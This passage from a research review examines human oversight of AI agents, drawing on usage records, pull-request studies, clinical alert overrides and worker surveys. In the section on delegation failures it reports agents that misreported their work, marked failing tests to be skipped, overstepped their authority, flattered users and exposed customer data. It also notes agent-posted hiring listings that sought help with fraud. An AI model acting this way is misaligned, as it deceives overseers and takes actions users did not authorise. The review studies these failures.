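| PowerPoint add-on | Provided unasked | 2.84 | 5.08 |

Unrequested help was more threatening than requested help in every comparison, but the difference was smaller when the help came from ChatGPT than when it came from a colleague. Whether people had asked ChatGPT for help explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how threatened they felt. People were about as willing to accept requested help from ChatGPT as unrequested help from a colleague.

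Having the machine wait for permission made no significant difference to how threatened people felt. This is a problem for designers who hope an approval step will make people welcome machine initiative. The step still serves its main purpose of giving people control over what happens, but they may resent being asked.

Participants only imagined these situations, so nobody accepted or refused real help. The messages differed in wording as well as in who started the exchange, and "Hey, let me help you with this" might annoy people whoever sent it. Harari and Amir also chose presentations because people see them as a sign of competence, so the finding probably applies better to a clerk who was proud of spotting odd prices before the software arrived than to a courier who gets every delivery from an app and has no draft of their own to defend.

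### AI agents that recruit people

AI agents now hand work to people too, usually because they are stuck. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) review evidence up to the end of August 2026. Agents typically ask people to supply missing information, approve an irreversible action, resolve a conflict between policies, or do something physical. Zhu and Cai class these requests as escalation, in which the agent keeps the job and a person settles one point. They found no general protocol that would let agents recruit people, pay them and check their work across institutions.

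*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents whose escalated questions queue for the same person. An agent that asks early can work on other parts of its task while it waits, but its question may delay another agent that can't find an answer on its own. The more independent work an agent has left, the sooner it may benefit from asking, which increases the load on the person. Agents can also withdraw questions that are still waiting. The penalty for asking depends on which other agents are waiting, rather than being fixed for each question as in Horvitz's rule.

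On RentAHuman, a marketplace launched in February 2026, agents can do more than escalate tasks to people. They can search for workers, post a paid task, choose an applicant, inspect the evidence and release the payment. The marketplace is a crude version of those that Tomašev and colleagues propose, in which people and agents would bid for tasks. In their terms, most of the work it offers people is "atomic execution", meaning narrow tasks with strict specifications.

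Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 publicly visible listings on February 20, 2026. The homepage showed 12,049 "total bounties" at the time. One listing can offer places to hundreds of workers, and the 303 listings offered exactly 12,049 places in total, so the homepage figure is almost certainly the number of places.

The number of these tasks that came from software depends on the counting method. Mehta and Deshkumar looked at how each listing reached the site. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, collected 981 listings on May 31, all but one from RentAHuman, and recorded the label on each requester's account. Removing advertisements and other posts that contained no task left 779 listings.

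| What the researchers counted | Software or agent | Person | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route to the site, February | 99 (33%) | 204 (67%) | 0 |
| Account label, February | 0 | 300 (99%) | 3 (1%) |
| Account label, May | 72 (9%) | 676 (87%) | 31 (4%) |

The February rows describe the same 303 listings. All 99 that arrived through software channels were labeled "human", so the label is nearly useless for identifying posts by agents, and the 9 percent in May is not evidence that agents were leaving the site. The route is a better measure but still imperfect. At least 99 of the February listings were posted through software, and the number could be higher because an agent that operates a web browser looks like a person. A person can also write a task and post it through a software channel, so nobody can tell from these records how many of the tasks an agent thought of by itself.

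The 303 listings attracted 50,953 applications, and the median pay was $25 per worker. Much less work may have followed, since 35 of the 37 listings marked as completed showed no places filled. Some listings sought help with fraud or other abuse.

The May audit examined what workers had to do to prove they had finished. Of the 779 listings, 48.5 percent required action in the physical world, 37.1 percent asked for a photo, 30.9 percent asked for proof of identity and 19.4 percent involved repeated checks. Just over half of the listings had already been cancelled, so these figures describe what requesters asked for and may not reflect what workers provided.

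Of the listings with an agent or bot label, 75 percent involved physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55 percent of those labelled human. The agent listings came from only 20 account names, and YeckehZaare chose this comparison after seeing the data, so the pattern is at best a hypothesis. It is a reasonable one, because an agent can't inspect the work in person and has to ask the worker for evidence. Tomašev and colleagues want the two sides to negotiate monitoring before the work starts, which would at least let workers object to handing over an identity document for a $25 task.

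### What an executor can see

Executors are well placed to notice facts the software lacks. The packer can see that an item will not fit, and the merchant may know why a new product is about to sell. If they can act on what they know, they correct errors that a manager looking at a screen would miss.

Workers often find it harder to correct an unfair assignment from a machine than to recognize one. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) found that warehouse workers could not just blame such an assignment on a system error and had to plead their case to a manager. The manager's willingness to look into the circumstances then mattered as much as the algorithm, so a worker's ability to correct the machine may depend on who is managing the shift.

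The purpose of a task is much harder to see for the worker than for whoever assigns it. Workers on RentAHuman see a description of the task but not what it is for, and they cannot reliably tell whether a person or a program is hiring them. Someone who photographs a shopfront for $25 can confirm that the shop is open, but cannot tell whether the photo is for a map, a debt collector or a burglar, because the picture would be the same in each case.

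The clerk at the invoice company knows more than that, but has a similar blind spot. The clerk can learn from one phone call that a supplier raised its price in March with the buyer's consent, and then close the case. But the clerk can't see that the software opened forty cases against the same supplier this week, because the other thirty-nine went to colleagues.

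## What usage records show about reviewers

A company that sells an AI agent can count every approval, refusal and interruption by its users. Hospitals hold similar records of the warnings that doctors dismiss, and code-hosting sites record the changes that programmers accept. These records cover months or years of reviewers' ordinary work, so they can capture habits that short experiments miss. But most don't include the correct decision, so researchers can seldom calculate the share of errors that reviewers catch.

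### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two kinds of record from late 2025 and early 2026. The first is whole Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic divided into turns. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The second is individual tool calls, such as running a command or sending a message, made through the public API that other companies use to build Claude into their own products. Anthropic could not reliably link these calls into tasks. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data, so Claude classified it.

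Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions ran about 20 percent of them with full auto-approval, in which the agent acts without asking permission. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent among people with about 10 sessions.

Anthropic thinks users shift from judging actions to monitoring the agent as they gain experience. New users approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder is more sceptical in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, since even experienced users leave the agent alone more than 90 percent of the time. People who had largely stopped checking would also use auto-approval more, and they would still interrupt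 an agent that had frozen.

The reasons for interrupting partly support both readings. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 percent supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they supply missing context or a correction in about 3 percent of their turns, compared with 1.6 percent for new users.

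The switch to auto-approval could explain the whole rise in interruptions even if no one became more watchful. If auto-approval covers 20 percent of new users' turns and 40 percent of experienced users' turns, and both groups interrupt 1 percent of manually approved turns and 21 percent of auto-approved ones, the totals would match the observed 5 and 9 percent. Such a wide gap between manual and auto-approved turns seems unlikely, so other things probably changed too. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, as Anthropic notes, or leave the agent running longer, which allows more time for an interruption.

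The experienced users may also have differed from newer users from the start. Anthropic's curves cover only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, and it published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use a coding agent that heavily may have disliked approval prompts from the first week. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, and part of the rise may have come from people finding the setting that turned it off.

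### How to tell monitoring from neglect

If experienced users are monitoring the agent, they should interrupt soon after it goes wrong, and more often before harmful actions than before harmless ones. If they have stopped checking, most of their interruptions should come when the agent freezes or the damage is already visible. Anthropic could look for these patterns in its records. It could also publish interruption rates for the same users over time, per minute of work and separately for each approval mode. The current rate is per turn, so it counts a 45-second turn, about the median, the same as a 45-minute one. A more direct test would be to plant a harmless mistake in the auto-approved sessions of consenting users, much like the planted commands in the study of 1,053 testers.

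In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues analysed the records of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found that more than 10 percent of users manage three or more agents simultaneously at some point each week. Those users can't read everything as it happens, so at least some of their oversight has to be periodic checks.

Checking less can also be a sensible response to a better agent. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People with fewer errors to correct will intervene less even if they watch as closely as before.

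The agent starts some of the checking itself. As tasks became more complex, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often, and its questions increased faster than users' interruptions. The most common reason it stopped was to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops), while 11 percent of stops were to request approval or confirmation. A user who has stopped watching can still answer these questions. But Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask at the wrong moments, and Claude can't ask about a problem it hasn't detected.

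### Human involvement outside coding sessions

In the API records, Claude found some form of human involvement in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code. On highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler, it found involvement in 67 percent. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may account for a disproportionate share of complex tasks.

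These percentages are upper bounds. When Anthropic checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. A transcript might contain a person's message only because the agent was moderating it. A supplier's email in the invoice software's records could mislead Claude in the same way. The percentages may also miss some human involvement, since a company might have people review the agent's output later, outside the records Anthropic can see.

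Only 0.8 percent of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This is a percentage of individual tool calls, so it can't show how many tasks end in an irreversible action. If the invoice software made 124 calls to read contracts and compare prices for each case, then one call to send a demand, 0.8 percent of its actions would be irreversible even though every case ended with one. Long tasks also contribute more calls to the sample than short ones.

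The API records also include work similar to what the invoice software does. Claude scored groups of similar tool calls for autonomy and risk, each from 1 to 10. Routine system health checks scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, and monitoring email and alerting staff to urgent messages scored 7.5 and 1.7. Machines probably start much of this work, but Anthropic doesn't report how closely anyone reviews it.

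The Claude Code figures, by contrast, come from interactive sessions, which people start. Anthropic later analyzed about 400,000 such sessions up to April 2026 and found that people generally decide what to build and the agent decides how. These reviewers, like the experiment participants who imagined having requested the tasks, probably know more about the work than a manager who receives a case from software.

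### Approved commands and rejected plans

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that developers approved 93 percent of permission prompts. Figures Anthropic published that August show 97 percent. If both counts used the same method, the refusal rate fell by more than half in five months. This could be because developers increasingly approved prompts out of habit, or because the agent proposed fewer bad commands.

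In the same August figures, users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, 13 times the rate at which they refuse permission prompts. People who approve commands without reading them evidently don't treat every request that way. A plan arrives before the work begins, is usually written in ordinary language and concerns what the user wants, which the user knows better than anyone. A permission prompt may contain a long shell command and arrive halfway through a task the user wants finished. The invoice company might therefore ask the manager which suppliers to pursue this month, as well as (or even instead of) asking about each of 400 demands.

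The contrast doesn't prove that people review plans well. Rejecting a plan may be the easiest way to add a detail, and people who ask for a plan may be more careful than those who don't. If 39 percent of plans and 3 percent of commands needed changing, perfect reviewers could have produced both rates.

The 97 percent also leaves out everything users let through without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62 percent of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. As of June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules to approve certain shell commands in advance. Many of these rules covered any command that runs through Python or a similar interpreter, which permits almost anything because the agent can put any code in a script. A developer with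 such a rule might carefully read the few remaining prompts but never see far more dangerous commands before they run.

Later approval rates will be hard to compare with these. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, current versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode, which replaces permission prompts with the automated check. Most manual approvals will now come from people who chose to keep the prompts, or from sessions where Claude Code resumes prompting because the automated check has blocked too many actions.

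### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared how much harm occurred in the two modes. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of flagged auto mode sessions. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level.

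Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what else the pipeline flagged. In the following invented example, the two modes are equally dangerous and the pipeline flags every harmful session.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 63 |
| Sessions the pipeline flags | 1,000 | 2,625 |
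| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

Auto mode may look much safer here only because the pipeline flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode than in manual mode, which could happen if auto mode sessions run longer and so contain more to flag. If the pipeline instead flagged fewer harmless sessions in auto mode, the true advantage of auto mode is larger than the published one. Either is possible, because Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind the pipeline flagged, or out of how many.

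Users also choose their mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If they follow that advice, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious damage.

The label "manual" is also misleading, because a session with manual approval can contain commands that a broad rule allowed in advance. Some of the harm may therefore have come from commands nobody saw. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, so the comparison may partly reflect how dangerous those rules are rather than how well people review. A company could address that danger by removing the rules.

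Counting harm per session in a random sample of all sessions would avoid the problem with flagging. Following the same users before and after a change in their default mode would help with the problem of choice. Anthropic changed the default at different times for different plans, which may allow a useful comparison if it kept the necessary records.

### Pull requests from bots and agents

Software projects have had machine-started proposals for years. A dependency bot opens a pull request when there is a new version of outside code that a project relies on. Maintainers then judge a proposal that nobody on the project requested. Wyrich and colleagues (2021) found that people merged 37 percent of pull requests from bots and 73 percent of those from humans. Alfadel and colleagues (2021) found that projects declined a third of the security updates from Dependabot, GitHub's dependency bot. *Merged,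 Not Measured* (2026) summarises both results.

A low merge rate could mean that maintainers examine bots' proposals closely or that they ignore them. Earlier research on human contributors suggests that reputation matters a great deal. In a 2014 study of 659,501 pull requests, a contributor's earlier dealings with the project and social ties to its maintainers mattered more for acceptance than whether the change included tests. People who had abandoned their pull requests most often blamed a lack of response from the maintainers. Bots have no social ties to maintainers and don't complain when their pull requests go unanswered.

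AI agents have greatly increased the number of proposals. GitHub counted 110 million pull requests in September 2026 that began with an agent's draft, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That was over 40 percent of the total, up from 17 percent in March. The count presumably includes much work that a developer started by asking an agent to do it.

Findings on whether anyone reviews these proposals have changed quickly. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a 2026 study in which most AI-generated pull requests received no human review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) tracked public projects and found that the share of agents' pull requests merged without review fell from over 50 percent to roughly 12 percent by February 2026. The share for humans' pull requests was about 14 percent. The two findings may differ because they cover different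 months or samples.

Projects also seem to choose which changes to review. In projects that merged some pull requests without review, 69 percent of agents' changes to tests were merged unreviewed, compared with 41 percent of their changes to the structure of the code and 25 percent of their bug fixes. The rates for humans' pull requests varied only from 8 to 14 percent. Maintainers may be concentrating on the changes they consider risky. But an agent's faulty test can make its later mistakes harder to detect, so skipping review of tests is not obviously safe.

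Projects merged agents' pull requests faster than humans' in every month of that study. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found faster merging for all five agents it examined, but pull requests from four of them attracted more comments on average than humans' did. Small, focused changes might be quick to merge, and a developer who asked an agent for a change may already be waiting to accept it. The times are also poor evidence of hasty review because *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) measures from when a pull request is opened to when it is merged or closed. A request that waits three days and then gets ten seconds of attention is recorded as taking three days.

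Merging is a weak sign of the code's later quality too, according to a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes also cited in *Merged, Not Measured*. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) describes a manual inspection of 717 pull requests from agents. Some rejections came from the project's workflow rather than any failure by the agent, and others had no documented reason. Some merged requests contained changes that the reviewers had made themselves. Those merges would count as successes for the agent, although a person had found something to improve.

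### Overridden clinical alerts

When a doctor enters a prescription, hospital software may automatically check it and interrupt with a warning about the dose, an allergy or another drug. Clinicians override, or dismiss, many of these alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies in which average override rates ranged from about 46 to 96 percent, and the share of overrides that expert reviewers judged appropriate ranged from about 29 to 100 percent. A high override rate can therefore mean that doctors are ignoring good warnings or that the software produces useless ones.

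Researchers can assess overridden warnings by checking the patients' records. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined warnings about drugs that can be dangerous for people with poor kidney function. Clinicians had overridden about 78 percent of them. The researchers sampled 300 overrides, 200 from clinicians who overrode most often and 100 from others. One researcher collected the relevant facts from each patient's record, a physician judged the case against set criteria, and a third reviewer helped settle disagreements.

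Only about three in ten overrides were appropriate, and the rate was nearly the same among frequent and less frequent overriders. Counting overrides would therefore have done little to help a hospital identify doctors who were making bad decisions. The reviewers may have misjudged some overrides because they lacked information the doctors had, such as unrecorded comments from patients, but that seems unlikely to explain why they judged about seven in ten inappropriate.

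Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, assessed both whether alerts in Saudi Arabia from 2015 to 2017 should have appeared and whether clinicians were right to override them. A hospital that checks only the overrides might retrain its doctors when it should change what triggers the alerts.

Doctors who override most alerts are rejecting the machine's advice and developers who approve 97 percent of prompts are accepting its proposals, but both groups usually choose the button that lets them get on with their work. A company might therefore learn something by changing which button does that. If the invoice company replaced its approval gate with a veto window, the approval rate might stay high for reasons that have little to do with the demands.

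### Detection rates after exposure to AI

Researchers can also use hospital records to test Bainbridge's premise that skills fade without use. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, and detection software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. One common measure of the doctor's skill is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

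Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced AI software. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 examinations after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

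The study measured an outcome that matters to patients, and its result is what one would expect if doctors had come to rely on the software. But the study didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI or not. The patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from the earlier ones, and detection may have varied with the season or been falling already. The association remained after adjustment for other recorded factors, but unrecorded differences could still explain it.

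*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The study measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
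|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate changed significantly after removal. Once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination, the apparent gain among less experienced doctors almost vanished. Three doctors with below-average detection rates did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's overall rate. The experienced group's data fit poorly with a lasting loss as large as the Polish one but are compatible with a smaller loss. Three of the six experienced doctors found polyps less often afterwards, and three found them more often.

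Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have paid little attention to the software. Their detection rate didn't rise while they had it, and if they never relied on it, they would have had no reason to get worse without it.

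The evidence so far gives a company worried about its clerks reason to measure their unaided performance regularly, but not to assume that their skill will collapse. The weekly batch of unflagged invoices that would keep clerks in practice could also be used to measure their performance.

### What an approval records

Colonoscopy records are unusual because a laboratory can examine what the doctor removed. An approval log includes no comparable check of the reviewer's decisions. Suppose two invoice managers each receive 400 demands, of which 8 are wrong. Both would have a 98 percent approval rate if one rejected the 8 wrong demands and the other rejected 8 sound ones and sent all the wrong ones to suppliers.

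Asking reviewers to record a reason would help less than it seems. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin found that experts followed an AI agent's randomly assigned preference in 86 percent of analytical decisions. When asked to justify their choices, only 15 percent of the experts mentioned the agent in any answer. A manager could likewise copy the software's explanation into the record and sincerely regard it as their own.

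Access to the records is another obstacle. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of AI companies hold most of the data on real use, and that the analyses they publish often answer the companies' own questions. Anthropic has let three outside groups design studies of its usage data, while running the data collection itself. Outsiders with such access could request interruption rates by approval mode or the number of flagged sessions.

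Even complete access to usage records would not show what a reviewer was thinking. Timing can rule out some possibilities, since nobody can compare an invoice with a contract in one second. But a manager who approves an invoice after two minutes may have spent that time reading the contract or talking to a colleague.

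## What people say about the new roles

Researchers have to ask reviewers why they act as they do. Most of the people researchers have asked about AI agents are heavy users who start the agents' tasks themselves. Surveys of workers reach more people who get their tasks from software.

### Before, during and after a task

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who use coding agents at work, 12 of them daily. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience. The developers described four kinds of oversight work.

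| Kind of work | What developers do | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits beforehand | Write standing instructions and list things the agent may never delete | They know little about how the agent works, and several feel they have little control over it |
| Planning together | Revise a plan with the agent, split the work into small pieces, write the crucial lines themselves | They can't tell in advance how much detail the agent needs |
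| Watching live | Skim the agent's log and stop it if a run takes unusually long | Correcting an agent midway often fails, so they stop it and start again |
| Reviewing afterwards | Read the changed code and run tests | Code they didn't write is slow to understand, and every fix means reading it again |

The division owes something to the interviewers, who asked what people did before, during and after a task.

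Developers rarely watched the agent live, and most never followed its reasoning as it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that small tasks finish too quickly to need watching. These findings fit poorly with Anthropic's view that experienced users shift from approving actions to monitoring. But the interviews took place in July and August 2025, before most of Anthropic's records, and people may watch more closely now that agents work for longer.

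Developers reviewed the agent's code more or less carefully depending on how it would be used. One read and approved every line because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly what the code did. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

Two of the four kinds of work happen before the agent starts. The invoice manager does neither, because somebody else configured the software and nobody plans individual cases with it. Similarly, one of the 17 developers saw only the results of an agent that another team had set up. Reviewers of machine-started work may therefore have to rely on the last kind of oversight, without the preparation that makes it easier.

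### Shortcuts in review

The developers had found ways to avoid reading everything. Some checked the agent's plan instead of its code, assuming the agent had followed the plan. Some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Many skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything odd. When the work was unfamiliar, they tended to trust the agent. One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

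Another developer gave two agents the same request and felt more confident when they agreed, although two agents can easily misread an ambiguous request in the same way.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce too much to check. That is fair, though some shortcuts are better than others. Several participants pointed out that tests can be an excellent check if a person has made sure they cover what the code is supposed to do. If the agent wrote the tests too, they may repeat any misunderstanding it had of the task.

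Twelve of the 17 participants worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers. The other five described similar experiences, but nearly everyone worked at a well-funded technology firm and gave agents fairly small tasks. The interviews show that these practices exist but not how common they are, because they covered only 17 people, chosen for their heavy use of agents.

### What goes wrong when people delegate

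Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 posts from eight AI forums on Reddit, written between January 2025 and June 2026, for failures by AI agents. They counted cases where an agent handled a task in a way its user did not expect or want, but not cases where it lacked the ability. After reading some of the posts, they used a language model to search the rest. It found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. In a check against 95 posts that people had labelled, about 95 percent of the model's labels were right, but it missed about a third of the failures.

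The researchers sorted the failures into 23 types and seven groups.

| What the agent did | Share of failures | What one user described |
|---|---|---|
| Ran on, wasted resources or stopped early | 29.0% | Fifty separate model calls for work that a simple lookup could have done |
| Ignored instructions or the expected course | 26.8% | A long time spent reviewing a plan full of unnecessary parts |
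| Misreported its actions, tools or surroundings | 17.3% | An unfinished file, discovered only after the agent had reported it done |
| Misjudged its authority | 15.7% | Rewritten text when the user had wanted only advice |
| Was overconfident, flattering or too agreeable | 6.8% | Wrong answers, confidently presented |
| Exposed information | 2.5% | Customers' names and reservation times disclosed |
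| Met a target without doing the job | 1.9% | Support tickets marked as resolved before customers had confirmed it |

Developers who use these shortcuts would miss several of these failures. Departures from the expected course, such as an approved plan, made up 11.5 percent of the total, and someone who checked only the plan would not see them. False accounts of what the agent had done made up another 10.3 percent and could mislead anyone who skims summaries. One user asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and it marked them to be skipped.

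The percentages reflect what people chose to post. Reports of agents taking serious steps without asking were more than three times as common as reports of agents asking needlessly (4.2 against 1.2 percent). But people have little reason to post about a question that wastes a few seconds, even if it happens a hundred times a day, so the gap is poor evidence that approval requests are a minor burden.

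Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users in July and August 2026. Each read short scenarios about five types of failure, said whether they had experienced them, and rated their severity from 1 to 5. Bypassing security controls averaged 4.24 and exposing information 4.14, while needless requests for permission averaged 1.93. But only 5 of 17 people had experienced a bypass of security controls and only 1 of 14 an exposure of information, so the highest ratings came mostly from people imagining the failure. People who had experienced a failure generally rated it as less severe than those who had not.

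The ratings also do not measure lost work. Two participants described discarding the agent's work, and one then redid the fix by hand. They rated these failures "slightly serious" and "not at all serious". One Reddit user reported that supervising an agent took several times longer than doing the job alone, but the study did not measure the hours or money lost to the failures.

### Execution, involvement, leadership and authority

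When people say how much they want to delegate, they may be answering several questions at once. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 289 adults in the United States who had used AI before. Each person judged one randomly chosen task from each of nine areas of life, which gave 2,601 judgments across 45 tasks.

| Aspect of delegation | How the researchers measured it | Result |
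|---|---|---|
| Execution | How much of the task the AI should do | All of it 15.0%, a lot 25.8%, a moderate amount 25.6%, a little 17.7%, none 16.0% |
| Involvement | How much collaboration the task needs, on a five-point scale | Average 3.24 |
| Leadership | How far the AI should lead a joint effort, on a five-point scale | Average 2.65 |
| Final authority | Whether people mentioned it when describing how the AI should work | 8.8% of usable answers explicitly kept review, approval or the final say |

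People who wanted the AI to lead also wanted it to do more of the task. Once the researchers accounted for other factors, how much collaboration people thought a task needed made almost no difference to how much of it they wanted the AI to do. A person can therefore want the AI to do most of the work and still want to stay closely involved. A company that offers only "manual" and "automatic" modes would serve that person badly.

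Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want to keep oversight or final authority. One respondent, for example, wanted an AI to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than for the others because the researchers didn't ask directly about authority. The 8.8 percent could be far too low, since many people may have taken their right to refuse for granted. They also asked the open question only of people who wanted the AI to do at least part of the task. Asking whether the AI may complete each task without approval would give a much better estimate.

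The answers also varied by subject. People wanted the AI to do everything in 25.3 percent of judgments about communication but only 11.1 percent of those about professional work.

*How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of who decides when the AI acts, which none of the four aspects covers. Of 66 participants solving sliding-block puzzles, 22 could ask for help with a button, 22 received it automatically after a period of inactivity, and 22 had no help. The automatic group performed about as well as the button group and viewed the AI more positively.

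Harari and Amir, by contrast, found that unrequested help was more threatening than requested help. One possible reason for the difference is that the puzzle solvers had set the timer themselves and chosen how many moves the AI would make, and they could stop it at any point. People may accept a machine's timing more readily when they have chosen the trigger, but the invoice manager has not chosen it.

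### Workers who take tasks from software

The largest survey of people who take tasks from software comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. According to its *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), software automatically allocates working hours to 24 percent of EU workers and tasks to 21 percent. In Poland, 40 percent of workers get tasks this way.

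Employers report much higher figures. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. Its *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports that 90 percent of managers in the United States, an average of 79 percent in four European countries and 40 percent in Japan said their firms had at least one tool that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. These figures and the Commission's can both be right, because the OECD counts a firm as a user if it has any of 15 kinds of tool, even if the tool affects only one department, whereas the Commission's survey counts the workers affected.

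*Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) examines working conditions using the Commission's survey of 70,316 people. About 7 percent of workers, mostly in sectors such as mining, transport and logistics, had software that both tracked their location and directed their work. They reported more stress and less autonomy and flexibility. So did the 2 percent who were subject to every main type of digital monitoring and algorithmic management. Another 9 percent, typically in offices, had software that monitored their computer activity and evaluated their performance. The study found no significant harm in this group.

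The stress can't all be blamed on machine-assigned tasks. The workers in the first group were also tracked, and driving a lorry or working in a mine may have been stressful before the software arrived. The invoice clerk doesn't fit either group well, because the clerk works in an office but takes tasks from a queue. A study for the European Parliament, EPRS (2025), reports that these tools often make work more intense, even though most of them assist human managers rather than replace their decisions.

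It is hard to tell from the surveys how many workers can contest the software's decisions. Nearly 90 percent of the managers in the OECD survey said their firm had at least one safeguard, but a complaint channel is only one of several measures that counted as a safeguard. The most common was a set of guidelines, followed by consulting workers or their representatives. A firm could have both and still give a packer no way to challenge a particular assignment.

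Managers may also struggle to help a worker who objects. Of the managers whose firms used such tools, 28 percent said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27 percent said they could not follow the software's logic.

### Wanting authority and approving without reading

Many survey respondents want a say before a machine does something important. Yet developers approve 97 percent of permission prompts, probably often without reading them. These are different groups, and the survey respondents were imagining agents rather than using them, but the same person could easily want a say and still approve prompts without reading them.

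If one request in 500 is harmful and each takes 30 seconds to read, a person has to read for more than four hours, on average, to find a harmful one. Someone answering a survey thinks about the harmful request and wants to be able to stop it, but at work the same person mostly reads harmless requests.

People may also exercise their authority at other stages of the work. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than commands, and the developers in the interviews put much of their effort into planning and final review. A developer who approves a command unread may still read the finished code. Other people may just like being asked. A manager who approves 400 demands unread keeps the right to refuse any of them, but that right is of little use if the manager can't tell which one to refuse.

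An experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers could ask people which actions they want to approve, then plant harmless errors in the approval requests and in the finished work. People who have moved their attention to the final review should catch many of the errors in the finished work, while people who merely like being asked should miss most of the errors in both places.

Behavioural evidence is less direct. *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) gave 50 students an AI assistant for managing a website. The students sent it about as many messages per task when deleting records as when reading them (0.39 in both cases), although deletions are harder to undo. They may have been equally willing to delegate risky work, or they may have worded risky requests more carefully, which a message count can't detect. The paper describes this result as inconclusive.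 About half of the variation in use of the assistant came from differences between students, so an average preference may describe few of them well.

The precautions people imagine taking can differ from the ones they adopt. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, people who had only imagined a failure were more likely to propose restricting the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one leaned more towards better instructions and checking by hand.

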